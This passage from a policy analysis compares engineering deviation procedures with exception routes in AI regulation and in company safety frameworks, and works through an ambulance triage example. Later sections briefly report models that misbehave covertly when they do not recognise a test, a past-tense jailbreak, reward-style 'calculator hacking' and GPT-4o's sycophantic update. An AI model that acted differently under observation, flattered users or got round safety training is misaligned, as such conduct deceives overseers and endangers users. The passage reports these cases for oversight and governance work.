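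There is therefore strong evidence that these failures happen and moderate evidence that the conditions for them are widespread, but hardly any evidence on what share of properly approved deviations end in harm. To find out, a regulator would need to follow many approved deviations from approval to withdrawal, including the uneventful ones, and test some of the retired components.

### Warning signs

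A reviewer can still use the cases to decide where to look first. Each of these signs is something to check in the records or on site:

- **Repeat approvals.** The same fault has had several approvals, and the damage in the latest one is worse than in the first. Putting the measurements in date order makes this easy to see.
- **No refusals.** Nobody can produce a request that the approver turned down or sent back.
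- **One person on both sides.** Whoever imposed a restriction can also lift it, and more senior managers don't hear about it.
- **A convenient expiry date.** The permission ends at the next planned shutdown, and nobody can explain why the component should last until then.
- **Unseen damage.** The request relies on an inspection, but the inspector could not see the part most likely to fail.
- **Success as evidence.** The main argument for another month is that nothing happened last month.
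- **Bypassed protection.** Blocks, keys or jumper wires are missing from their store, or operators cancel alarms without logging the reason.
- **Mismatched papers.** The certificate for the installed part differs from the specification, or nobody can find it.
- **Informal questions.** Fitters noticed something odd and asked an engineer, but neither of them wrote it down.

Even a well-run site will show some of these signs. An approver may have no refusals on record because engineers withdraw weak requests before anyone senior sees them, and a planned shutdown may be the safest time for a repair. A sign is a reason to ask for the evidence behind an approval, and the deviation should end if nobody can supply that evidence.

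False records are harder to spot, because a made-up entry looks the same as a true one. The reviewer has to compare a random sample of entries with evidence the maintenance team does not control, such as video or gate logs. If one in five entries is false, a reviewer who checks ten has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If one in 20 is false, the chance falls to 40 per cent, and the reviewer has to check 59 entries to raise it to 95 per cent.

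## Exceptions in current AI rules and company frameworks

Nobody at Mottarone or in Lisbon asked for a deviation, so no independent engineer could refuse one. Organisations whose AI systems miss a requirement may also keep using them without asking, especially if there is no formal process for requesting an exception. By December 2026 governments and AI developers had created several such processes. Most of them excuse missing or unfinished checks, and few deal with systems that have failed a check.

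### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run gas and electricity networks, recognise faces or sort emergency patients. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. Article 46 allows exceptions to the assessment.

Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, authorise a specific system in its own country before the assessment is complete. The request must be justified by exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. During an epidemic, for example, a hospital might want a triage system that its provider has not finished assessing. The permission lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the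 assessment, but the article sets no maximum.

The authority may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A provider therefore can't use Article 46 for a system it knows has failed. The exception is like allowing a crane to lift with a new rope before the rope's test certificate has arrived.

The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about the permission, but does not have to tell the public. The Commission and those states have 15 days to object, and if the Commission decides the permission was unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

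Police and civil protection services may act without prior permission in an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to someone's life. They must ask for permission during or after the use, "without undue delay", a vaguer deadline than the one-hour limit for reporting an emergency departure at an American nuclear plant. If the authority refuses, the services must stop the use at once and discard all results and outputs.

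Discarding the outputs is a good rule because it removes some of the benefit of acting without permission, but it works better for some uses than others. Police can delete a face match, but if they have already used it to find and question someone, they will still know who that person is.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act containing Article 46, so the article appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. It will have little practical effect before December 2027, because until then providers don't have to meet the requirements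 that the authority would check.

Even after that date, few providers may need it. Providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, and only some biometric systems need an outside body. Finishing its own assessment might be quicker for a provider than getting an authority's permission to postpone it.

Article 46 also does not cover AI in products such as medical devices, where only the exceptions in the product's own law apply. The amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main regime too, so an AI system that acts as a safety component on a crane will come under the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

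A much broader exception requires no application. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the European Union set no deadline for the others. Nobody has to assess whether these older systems are safe enough or add compensating measures. In practice, frequent updates may limit the exception by changing the design significantly.

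Providers can also test unfinished systems under supervision in a regulatory sandbox, which may include use in real conditions. The provider and the authorities agree on a time-limited plan with safeguards. A sandbox is closer to an engineering deviation than the exception for older systems is, although its purpose is to develop a product.

### Waivers in US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules in memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure and the movement of industrial equipment that could seriously injure someone.

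Agencies had a year to put seven minimum practices in place:

- testing before use
- an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system
- continuing monitoring
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and appeals for people whom the decisions affect, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate.

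If a high-impact use does not comply with a requirement, the agency must safely stop using the AI function unless its chief AI officer waives that requirement. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in that setting. The officer must find that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

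The first ground resembles the argument that stopping can be dangerous. For example, an automatic safety device may have to act before anyone could approve it, so requiring human approval could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. OMB uses this example to explain its rule on human oversight, but still expects the agency to work out another form of oversight.

The second ground is weaker because the officer doesn't have to find that the system is safe enough without the missing practice. An agency that relies heavily on a system can more easily call a requirement an unacceptable impediment, but heavy reliance also makes errors more harmful.

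The officer may not delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days with the supporting evidence, and must reassess the waiver if conditions change significantly. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and policy allow, or state that it has no waivers. These duties are stricter than those in many engineering regimes, where a company might never report a deviation to anyone outside it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to provide information about their waivers alongside their yearly inventories of AI uses.

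However, the chief AI officer is poorly placed to act as an independent reviewer. The first duty OMB lists for the role is to promote AI innovation and adoption, so the official who promotes AI in the agency also decides when the agency may leave out safeguards. OMB tells these officers to coordinate with other officials but does not require anyone else's agreement.

A waiver also has no end date, though the officer must certify each year that it is still valid. The waiver clause does not require compensating measures or a plan to meet the waived requirement later.

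An agency can add stricter conditions. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a clear written determination.

Another gap in the rules is that OMB sets no pass mark for the tests, so each agency decides how much error is acceptable. The waiver covers a failure to follow the process. Suppose an agency's system wrongly rejects a tenth of valid benefit claims in testing. The agency needs no waiver if it completes the seven practices and an official signs to accept the risk. It would need one if it skipped the independent review, even if its system rejected no valid claims.

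Pilot programmes are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out when possible, and agencies should still follow the practices where practicable. OMB does not define "limited", so a long pilot could serve as an unacknowledged waiver.

### How many waivers agencies have reported

Agencies appear to have used very few waivers. The deadline for the seven practices was 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers responses and inventories from soon afterwards, in which most agencies did not mention waivers. It names one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned.

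That waiver is odd because it excuses the laboratory from the independent review, but the department's inventory lists the tool as not high-impact. If that listing is correct, the requirement did not apply. The count of one waiver is also incomplete. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies, and several large departments, including Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services, had neither replied nor posted updated inventories.

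Some agencies had instead changed how they described a system. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot uses at its Oak Ridge laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the seven practices. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, leaving 90 in use.

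Relabelling a system can be correct. An office assistant that drafts emails, for example, is probably not a main basis for decisions about anyone's safety. But relabelling removes every requirement and involves no yearly review, whereas a waiver removes one or more requirements and must be recertified. If the original label was right, relabelling a system to avoid the rules is like reclassifying a crane's hoist rope as a tow rope after it fails inspection. A reviewer should look at the systems that changed category just before the deadline as well as the waivers.

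Other systems stayed in use without meeting every requirement. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency's one remaining high-impact use also had unmet requirements. These gaps were public, but under OMB's rules, both agencies should have stopped using the systems or obtained waivers.

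Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers were worth watching because they could show how the rules were working in practice. A rise in waivers might be a good sign if it meant agencies had begun to record exceptions they had previously made without permission.

### Urgent military need

The US Department of Defense has a separate directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, from their design to their use. Some of these weapons need two senior reviews on top of the usual weapons review, one before formal development and one before troops receive them.

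Three officials must approve the weapon at each of two reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest official, may waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need".

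This is a high level of approval, but the waiver removes the stage at which the three officials would question the evidence. An engineering deviation, by contrast, requires the operator to submit the failed component to extra review. A commander with an urgent need may have a good reason to accept a less reliable weapon, as a ship's master may have to use a worn line in a storm, but urgency is not evidence of how often the weapon will attack the wrong target. The Deputy Secretary could keep some of the protection by asking for a shorter review within days, or by limiting where troops may use the weapon. If the Deputy Secretary refuses the waiver, the weapon just has to go through the senior review.

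Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. The requirement sets no maximum duration, but lawmakers can ask why a waiver is still in force after its expected end date.

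How often the department has waived the senior review is unclear. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that all those that did had received waivers. Publishing a yearly count of reviews and waivers would show which is true without revealing anything about particular weapons.

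These terms may have changed since the Congressional Research Service described the waiver in March. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that.

### Risk acceptance in the EU's code of practice

Different EU rules apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. However, the European Union notes in its 2026 amendment that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company complies with the law.

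A company that signs the code's safety chapter must decide in advance how to judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. The company defines measurable tiers for each risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explains what makes the risk at each tier acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, weaknesses in its safeguards and later improvements in the model.

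Suppose a company decides that a model is unacceptable if, with safeguards on, it gives useful help in more than 20 of 1,000 simulated attempts to get instructions for a weapon. The company sets a margin of 10 below that limit because real attackers may be more persistent than its testers. A model that gives useful help 14 times is below the limit but inside the margin, so the company can't treat the risk as acceptable yet.

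If a risk is unacceptable, the company must make it acceptable before it continues developing, releasing or using the model. Where necessary, it must withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw it from the market. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the assessment. The code has no procedure for temporarily releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable, so on paper it is stricter than most engineering regimes.

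The main weakness is that the company chooses its own limit. A developer that struggles to meet 20 in 1,000 could raise the limit to 40 and pass. It would have to explain the change and send the new version of its framework to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, which could object. Engineers also revise limits, but a crane operator can't change the ISO standard to get one rope through inspection.

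### Missed requirements in company frameworks

Frontier developers also publish their own frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they expect to need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

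A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed something closer to a deviation. If a model needed stronger safeguards that couldn't be put in place immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until they were ready. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversaw the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. These might include blocking answers on a dangerous subject or sending such questions to a weaker model. They had to share their plan with the board and the trust that helps choose its members. If no interim measure was good enough, the company would impose stronger restrictions, such as replacing the model with a less capable one.

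These terms specified compensating measures, who had to approve them, and what would happen if the measures fell short. They set no deadline for the full safeguards, so a temporary measure could have become permanent. Both approvers worked for the company that wanted to release the model, although the board and trust would have known about the plan.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework and says the changes should make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, and rules for risk reports and their external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

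*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, says the risk reports appear every three to six months. They should be candid about the total risk from a model, even when the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This duty is useful because a company that reports only the added risk can make a dangerous model look harmless. But a report does not stop a release by itself, just as writing "113 per cent" in a crane's log does not protect anyone if the crane keeps lifting.

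The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide, and they may do so without the group's involvement. This resembles the offshore arrangement in which technical authorities can endorse an assessment but managers approve it.

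### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

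Anthropic's policy had a similar clause before the 2026 rewrite. Under it, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treat some protections as recommendations for the whole industry because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. Whether Google DeepMind follows the framework may depend on whether other companies do.

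No sensible crane rule would let an operator use a failed rope because the site next door uses one, since that doesn't make the operator's own rope less dangerous. Pointing to a competitor has some force with AI misuse, however, because people the second company would turn away may already be getting help from the first. Suppose 100 people a year would try to use AI for a serious attack, and a competitor's unguarded model already helps 90 of them. If a second company drops its filters, at most ten more people get help they could not get before.

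If the competitor later repairs its filters, the second company's model might be the only one helping all 100, so permission to relax a safeguard should end when the competitor's model becomes safe or leaves the market. OpenAI's published conditions include no such end point. They do make it harder for two companies to justify lower safeguards by citing each other's, since they can't both be the more protective one.

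The argument is much weaker for accidents that a model causes by itself, such as breaking into outside computers during a task. If two companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of such an accident per year, the chance of at least one accident is 1.99 per cent, so the second company almost doubles the risk. A clause about competitors should therefore apply only to safeguards against misuse, and only when the company can show that attackers have an equally useful alternative.

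A company can also avoid asking for an exception by changing its framework. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Under California's law, SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission to make the change.

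### Anthropic's decision to withhold new models

Anthropic made the opposite choice in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. These filters are safety-critical components because they are meant to stop people from getting harmful help, and Anthropic judged them inadequate for its next models.

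The pause lasts until a condition is met, which is the right way to end a restriction. If the pause had only an end date, the company could release the models then even if the filters were still poor.

The condition will be much more reliable if Anthropic defines "improve" beforehand, for example by how many of a fixed set of attacks the filters must block, and lets outside testers check the result.

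A pause on general release is also narrower than withdrawal. Staff or selected customers may still be able to use the new model, so the pause resembles restricting a crane to lighter loads. It reduces misuse by the public but does little to prevent harm from the model during the company's own work. If the filters are too weak for new models, someone should check whether they are strong enough for the models already on sale. The older models may be safe because they are less capable, but that needs evidence too.

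The decision shows that a leading developer can hold a product back voluntarily, even at a commercial cost. It is weak evidence that others would do the same, or that Anthropic would if a competitor were about to take its customers.

### Comparison with an engineering deviation

The table compares these routes with the main parts of an engineering deviation. One Anthropic entry covers its policy before the 2026 rewrite, and the other covers its current pause.

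| Route | What it excuses | Who decides | Compensating measures | When it ends | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | An unfinished assessment | A national authority | None required by the article | After a limited period, with no set maximum | The Commission and other EU countries |
| M-25-21 waiver | One or more minimum practices | The agency's chief AI officer | None required | No end date; yearly recertification | OMB and the public |
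| Directive 3000.09 waiver | Senior review of a weapon | Deputy Secretary of Defense | None mentioned by the Congressional Research Service | No set maximum; expected duration reported | Congressional defence committees |
| EU code of practice | Nothing; the risk must become acceptable first | The company | Required before it proceeds | Not applicable | The AI Office |
| Anthropic's former interim measures | Late safeguards | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Required | When the full safeguards are ready | The board and trust |
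| OpenAI's clause on competitors | Part of the required safeguards | The company's leaders | Safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's | No end date | The public |
| Google DeepMind's clause on other developers | Protections that others do not adopt | The company | None specified | No end date | Nobody specified |
| Anthropic's release pause | Nothing; it withholds the models | The company | Not applicable | When the filters improve | Announced publicly |

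None of the routes that grant an exception sets a maximum number of days for it, whereas an airline often has three or ten days to repair a broken instrument. Only Article 46 gives the decision to a body outside the organisation that wants to build or use the system. Unlike the EU code and Anthropic's former policy, the three government routes impose no general duty to add compensating measures.

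The government routes provide for better reporting. A waiver under M-25-21 should leave a public record, and one under Directive 3000.09 should be reported to Congress within a month. But none of the routes requires anyone to test, after the exception ends, whether the original risk estimate was right, as a laboratory can do by breaking a retired rope.

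## Applying the procedure to an AI system

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI model that listens to emergency calls as handlers answer them and rates how urgent each case is. The service's acceptance criterion is that the model may miss at most 2 per cent of life-threatening calls, where a miss means rating such a call as low priority. After an update, the service plays the model 2,000 recordings of past life-threatening calls, and it misses 70 of them, or 3.5 per cent. Another 2,000 recordings would have given a slightly different result, so the service also calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from about 2.7 to 4.3 per cent. The model has failed because even the low end of this interval is over the limit.

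The same day, a flood cuts off half the nurses who could rate the calls instead. The previous version of the model passed its tests, but the server it ran on is under water, and the supplier needs about 60 hours to set it up elsewhere. Assume the law lets the service decide what to do until then.

A limit of 2 per cent is probably stricter than real systems could meet. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies. In one randomised trial, a model's alerts caught 85 per cent of cardiac arrests, but giving those alerts to dispatchers did not significantly raise the share they recognised. A person and a model together don't reliably do better than either alone, so the service has to test the combination it plans to use.

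### What the recheck has to achieve

The main compensating measure is for nurses to recheck every call that the model rates low. To bring the upper estimate down to the limit, they must catch this share of the model's misses:

1 − (limit ÷ model's miss rate) = 1 − (2 ÷ 4.31) = 0.54, or 54 per cent

At the measured rate of 3.5 per cent, 43 per cent would be enough, but the service would then be assuming that its sample was not a lucky one.

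The service should test the nurses on the 70 calls that the model missed, because calls that are hard for a model may also be hard for a nurse. In one study that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the cardiac arrests a model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who said the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. The service mixes the 70 recordings with 130 recordings of minor calls and divides them among ten nurses, which takes each nurse under two hours. Before the test, the medical director sets the pass mark at 46 of the 70, the lowest score for which the confidence interval stays above 54 per cent. The nurses catch 49, or 70 per cent.

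The table compares the options. The service expects 1,200 calls a day, about 60 of them life-threatening, and the ten nurses who can get to work have 80 working hours a day between them. We assume that earlier audits and drills show roughly how many calls the nurses miss without the model.

| Option | Nurse hours needed each day | Life-threatening calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses rate every call in full | 120 | 1.5% of those they reach, but they can't reach a third of the calls |
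| Nurses use a short script | 60 | 3% |
| Updated model alone | 0 | 3.5%, perhaps 4.3% |
| Updated model, with nurses rechecking the 700 calls it rates low | 58 | 1.1%, perhaps 1.3% |

The last option looks clearly the best, but it depends on nurses doing as well on a real shift as they did in the test. People often accept a computer's advice even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers rated only 19.8 per cent of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 45.5 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent when it was right. Even 45.5 per cent would be too low for the nurses. The figures may not carry over, because reading mammograms differs from handling phone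 calls and the researchers made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, but the size of the effect is a good reason not to assume that 70 per cent will last.

Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received deliberately flawed advice in half their cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received sound advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors, in which showing an accuracy rating beside each piece of advice raised scores by 7.6 points. A plain warning may also help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who were warned said they had noticed errors, compared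 with 81.6 per cent of the others.

Hiding the model's rating from the nurses would not work here, because they would know that every call in their queue had a low rating. Only about two of the 700 calls would be life-threatening, so a nurse could hear hundreds of minor calls in a row and stop listening closely. It would be better to add 20 recordings of serious calls to the queue each day without telling the nurses which they are. The nurses would then have a reason to expect serious calls, and the service could measure how many of the recordings they catch.

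### Conditions, approval and expiry

The model can be much worse for one group of callers than its average suggests. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 test callers were speaking a second language, and 30 of the 70 misses were on their calls. The model then misses 15 per cent of their life-threatening calls, and the recheck would have to catch 87 per cent of those misses to meet the limit. Those callers should go straight to a nurse. With that change and the test calls, the nurses need about 66 of their 80 hours.

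The deviation record might read:

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| System | Triage model, version 8, hosted by the supplier |
| Criterion failed | The model missed 70 of 2,000 life-threatening calls (3.5%), against a limit of 2% |
| Evidence | Nurses caught 49 of the 70 in a mixed test |
| Not known | Why the update made the model worse; how well it rates calls about the flood |
| Permitted use | Rating calls from this service's area |
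| Compensating measures | A nurse rechecks every low rating within ten minutes; second-language callers go straight to a nurse; 20 test calls a day; the supplier makes no changes to the model |
| Events that end it early | Rechecks fall more than ten minutes behind; nurses catch ten or fewer of a day's test calls; nurses find six real misses in a day; anyone changes the model; enough nurses return to rate every call |
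| Approval | Medical director, operations director and regional health authority, by name |
| Expiry | 72 hours after approval, or when the old version is working if that is earlier |
| Fallback | The short script |

The ten-minute limit is there because catching a cardiac arrest after half an hour is no use to the patient. The limit of six real misses is meant to show whether the model is doing worse in the flood than in the test. Even at the upper estimate of 4.3 per cent, the nurses should find that many on only about one day in 100. The limit on test calls will give more false alarms. If the nurses still catch 70 per cent of test calls on average, they will catch ten or fewer of the 20 on about one day in 20. These false alarms seem acceptable when the alternative is to learn from a death that the nurses are catching fewer calls.

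The medical director acts as the technical authority and should not report to the operations director, who needs the calls answered. The supplier provides evidence but has no vote. Callers bear the risk, but nobody can ask them to accept it, so the health authority agrees on their behalf, as under NASA's procedure. Of the 72 hours, 60 are for restoring the old version and 12 are for checking it.

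Afterwards, the service should compare its ratings with hospital records, much as the crane's operator broke the old rope. Of about 180 life-threatening calls over three days, the service should expect to have missed about two, or about six if the recheck had been useless. Counts this small are weak evidence of whether the recheck worked, so the service should also consider the results from the 60 test calls.

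### When the answer is to stop

Suppose the nurses had caught only 15 of the 70 recordings. The combination would miss about 2.8 per cent of life-threatening calls, or perhaps 3.4 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the short script. The service should then switch the model off, because the script is about as good and doesn't depend on how the model handles a flood.

If they had caught 30, the upper estimate would be 2.5 per cent, which is better than the script but still over the limit, so the service could not approve 72 hours of use. The duty manager could reasonably keep the model on as an emergency measure, review the decision every few hours, and keep asking neighbouring services for nurses.

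The service would also have no good reason to request continued use of the failed model if all 20 nurses could get to work, because they would have 160 hours for 120 hours of calls and would miss only 1.5 per cent. If the supplier could restore the old version within an hour, the service should have it do that instead.

### A sample of behaviour is not a breaking strength

The crane's engineer could compare the rope's estimated strength with the load, and a laboratory could later check the estimate by breaking the rope. A test of an AI model shows only how it performed on a sample of cases. The confidence interval around 3.5 per cent accounts for chance in which recordings were sampled, but not for differences between last year's callers and next week's. The recordings may include very few calls about people trapped by water or poisoned by a generator running indoors.

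The test also has to use the whole system. In one study that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the speech-recognition software had a word error rate of 42 per cent. If the ambulance service had tested the model on typed transcripts, it would have missed errors like these. Flood calls may also come over worse phone lines. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) similarly notes that a chatbot's answers change with the interface and with access to web search. It argues that no regulator would accept a product safety test done once, in one setting, and reduced to a single pass rate.

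There is now some direct evidence on how well tests predict behaviour in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those after release. For kinds of banned content whose rate changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

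The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error was for a form of cheating that the researchers call calculator hacking, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed.

Playing recorded calls to the triage model is much the same method, so it could produce errors of a similar size. If the real miss rate were twice the measured one, the nurses would have to catch 71 per cent of the misses, but they caught 70 per cent. An error of that size matters far more than the difference between 3.5 and 4.3 per cent, so the record needs a limit on real misses as well as a good test result.

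Some models also behave differently when they show signs of recognising a test, a problem that rope inspectors don't face. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, its covert misbehaviour increased, and when they added reasoning about being tested, it decreased. This is probably a small worry for a triage model, because a recorded call looks much like a live one, but it is a serious worry for AI agents that work for hours with access to other computers.

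All this makes the test weaker evidence than it looks, but much of the evidence about the crane's rope was indirect too. The ambulance service has one advantage in that it can run the same model on 2,000 calls without wearing it out.

### Models change in steps, and copies share their faults

A rope mostly deteriorates gradually, so an inspection on the morning of a lift is good evidence of its condition that afternoon. A model does not wear, but an update can change it overnight. Its results can also change without an update, because different people start using it or someone publishes a new way around its safeguards. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past some models' safety training.

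An expiry date is therefore less useful for a model than for a rope, and a list of events that end the permission is more useful. Research on AI safety cases supports this. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was not capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long such a case stays valid and why. The reviewers worried most that developers are actively trying to add some of the abilities the argument relies on the model lacking, such as awareness of its situation. They want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

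The review also describes a gap between tests. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test are also below the danger level. This is a little like accepting a new rope because the last one passed, although the threshold is meant to leave room for some progress. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing each version with the previous one and linking live measurements to alert thresholds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that safety engineers keep reassessing a system until it leaves service, and criticises the idea that testing can stop once a developer has made one convincing case.

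Copies of a model are identical, so they share the same faults. If 30 ambulance services of the same size installed the same update, they would together miss about 63 life-threatening calls a day before any recheck. Each service might apply for its own deviation and see only the two or so calls a day that it misses itself. Only the supplier knows which services have the update, so it should have to tell all of them as soon as one reports a failure. Identical copies also have two benefits that ropes lack, because a test on one copy is good evidence about the rest, and one repair fixes them all.

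Before using a second model instead of the nurses, the service would need to run it on the 70 missed calls, because both models might miss the same ones. If two models each missed 3.5 per cent of calls independently, both would miss the same call only about 0.12 per cent of the time. But if the second model also missed half of the calls the first one missed, the figure would be 1.75 per cent, barely inside the limit. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models that share components are more likely to give correlated outputs.

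### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could endanger users' mental health. Releasing the update was a poor decision, but OpenAI withdrew it fairly quickly.

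Before the launch, the automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although its Model Spec, the written standard for how its models should behave, discourages it. The company weighed the good results against the testers' vague doubt and decided to launch the update.

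The good figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which OpenAI thinks probably made the flattery worse. The trial with users also measured what they liked. If users enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will do well on both the ratings and the trial, so the trial was not an independent check on the training.

This was not a deviation, because no test had failed. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's own stated approach. OpenAI had a requirement but no measurement for it, so the testers had no test result to support their doubt, rather like the fitters who raised an informal question in Lisbon. Someone could probably have resolved that doubt by spending a day writing prompts that invite flattery and comparing how the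 old and new versions responded.

OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behaviour problems even when the figures look good. Taken literally, that could let any tester with a doubt stop any release. A more workable rule would require a written answer to each doubt, naming the test that would resolve it, and delay the launch until the result is in.

The withdrawal went better. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users had the update for roughly four days, long enough to expose many people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could act this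 fast because it ran the model on its own computers and still had a version that worked.

### Planning for withdrawal

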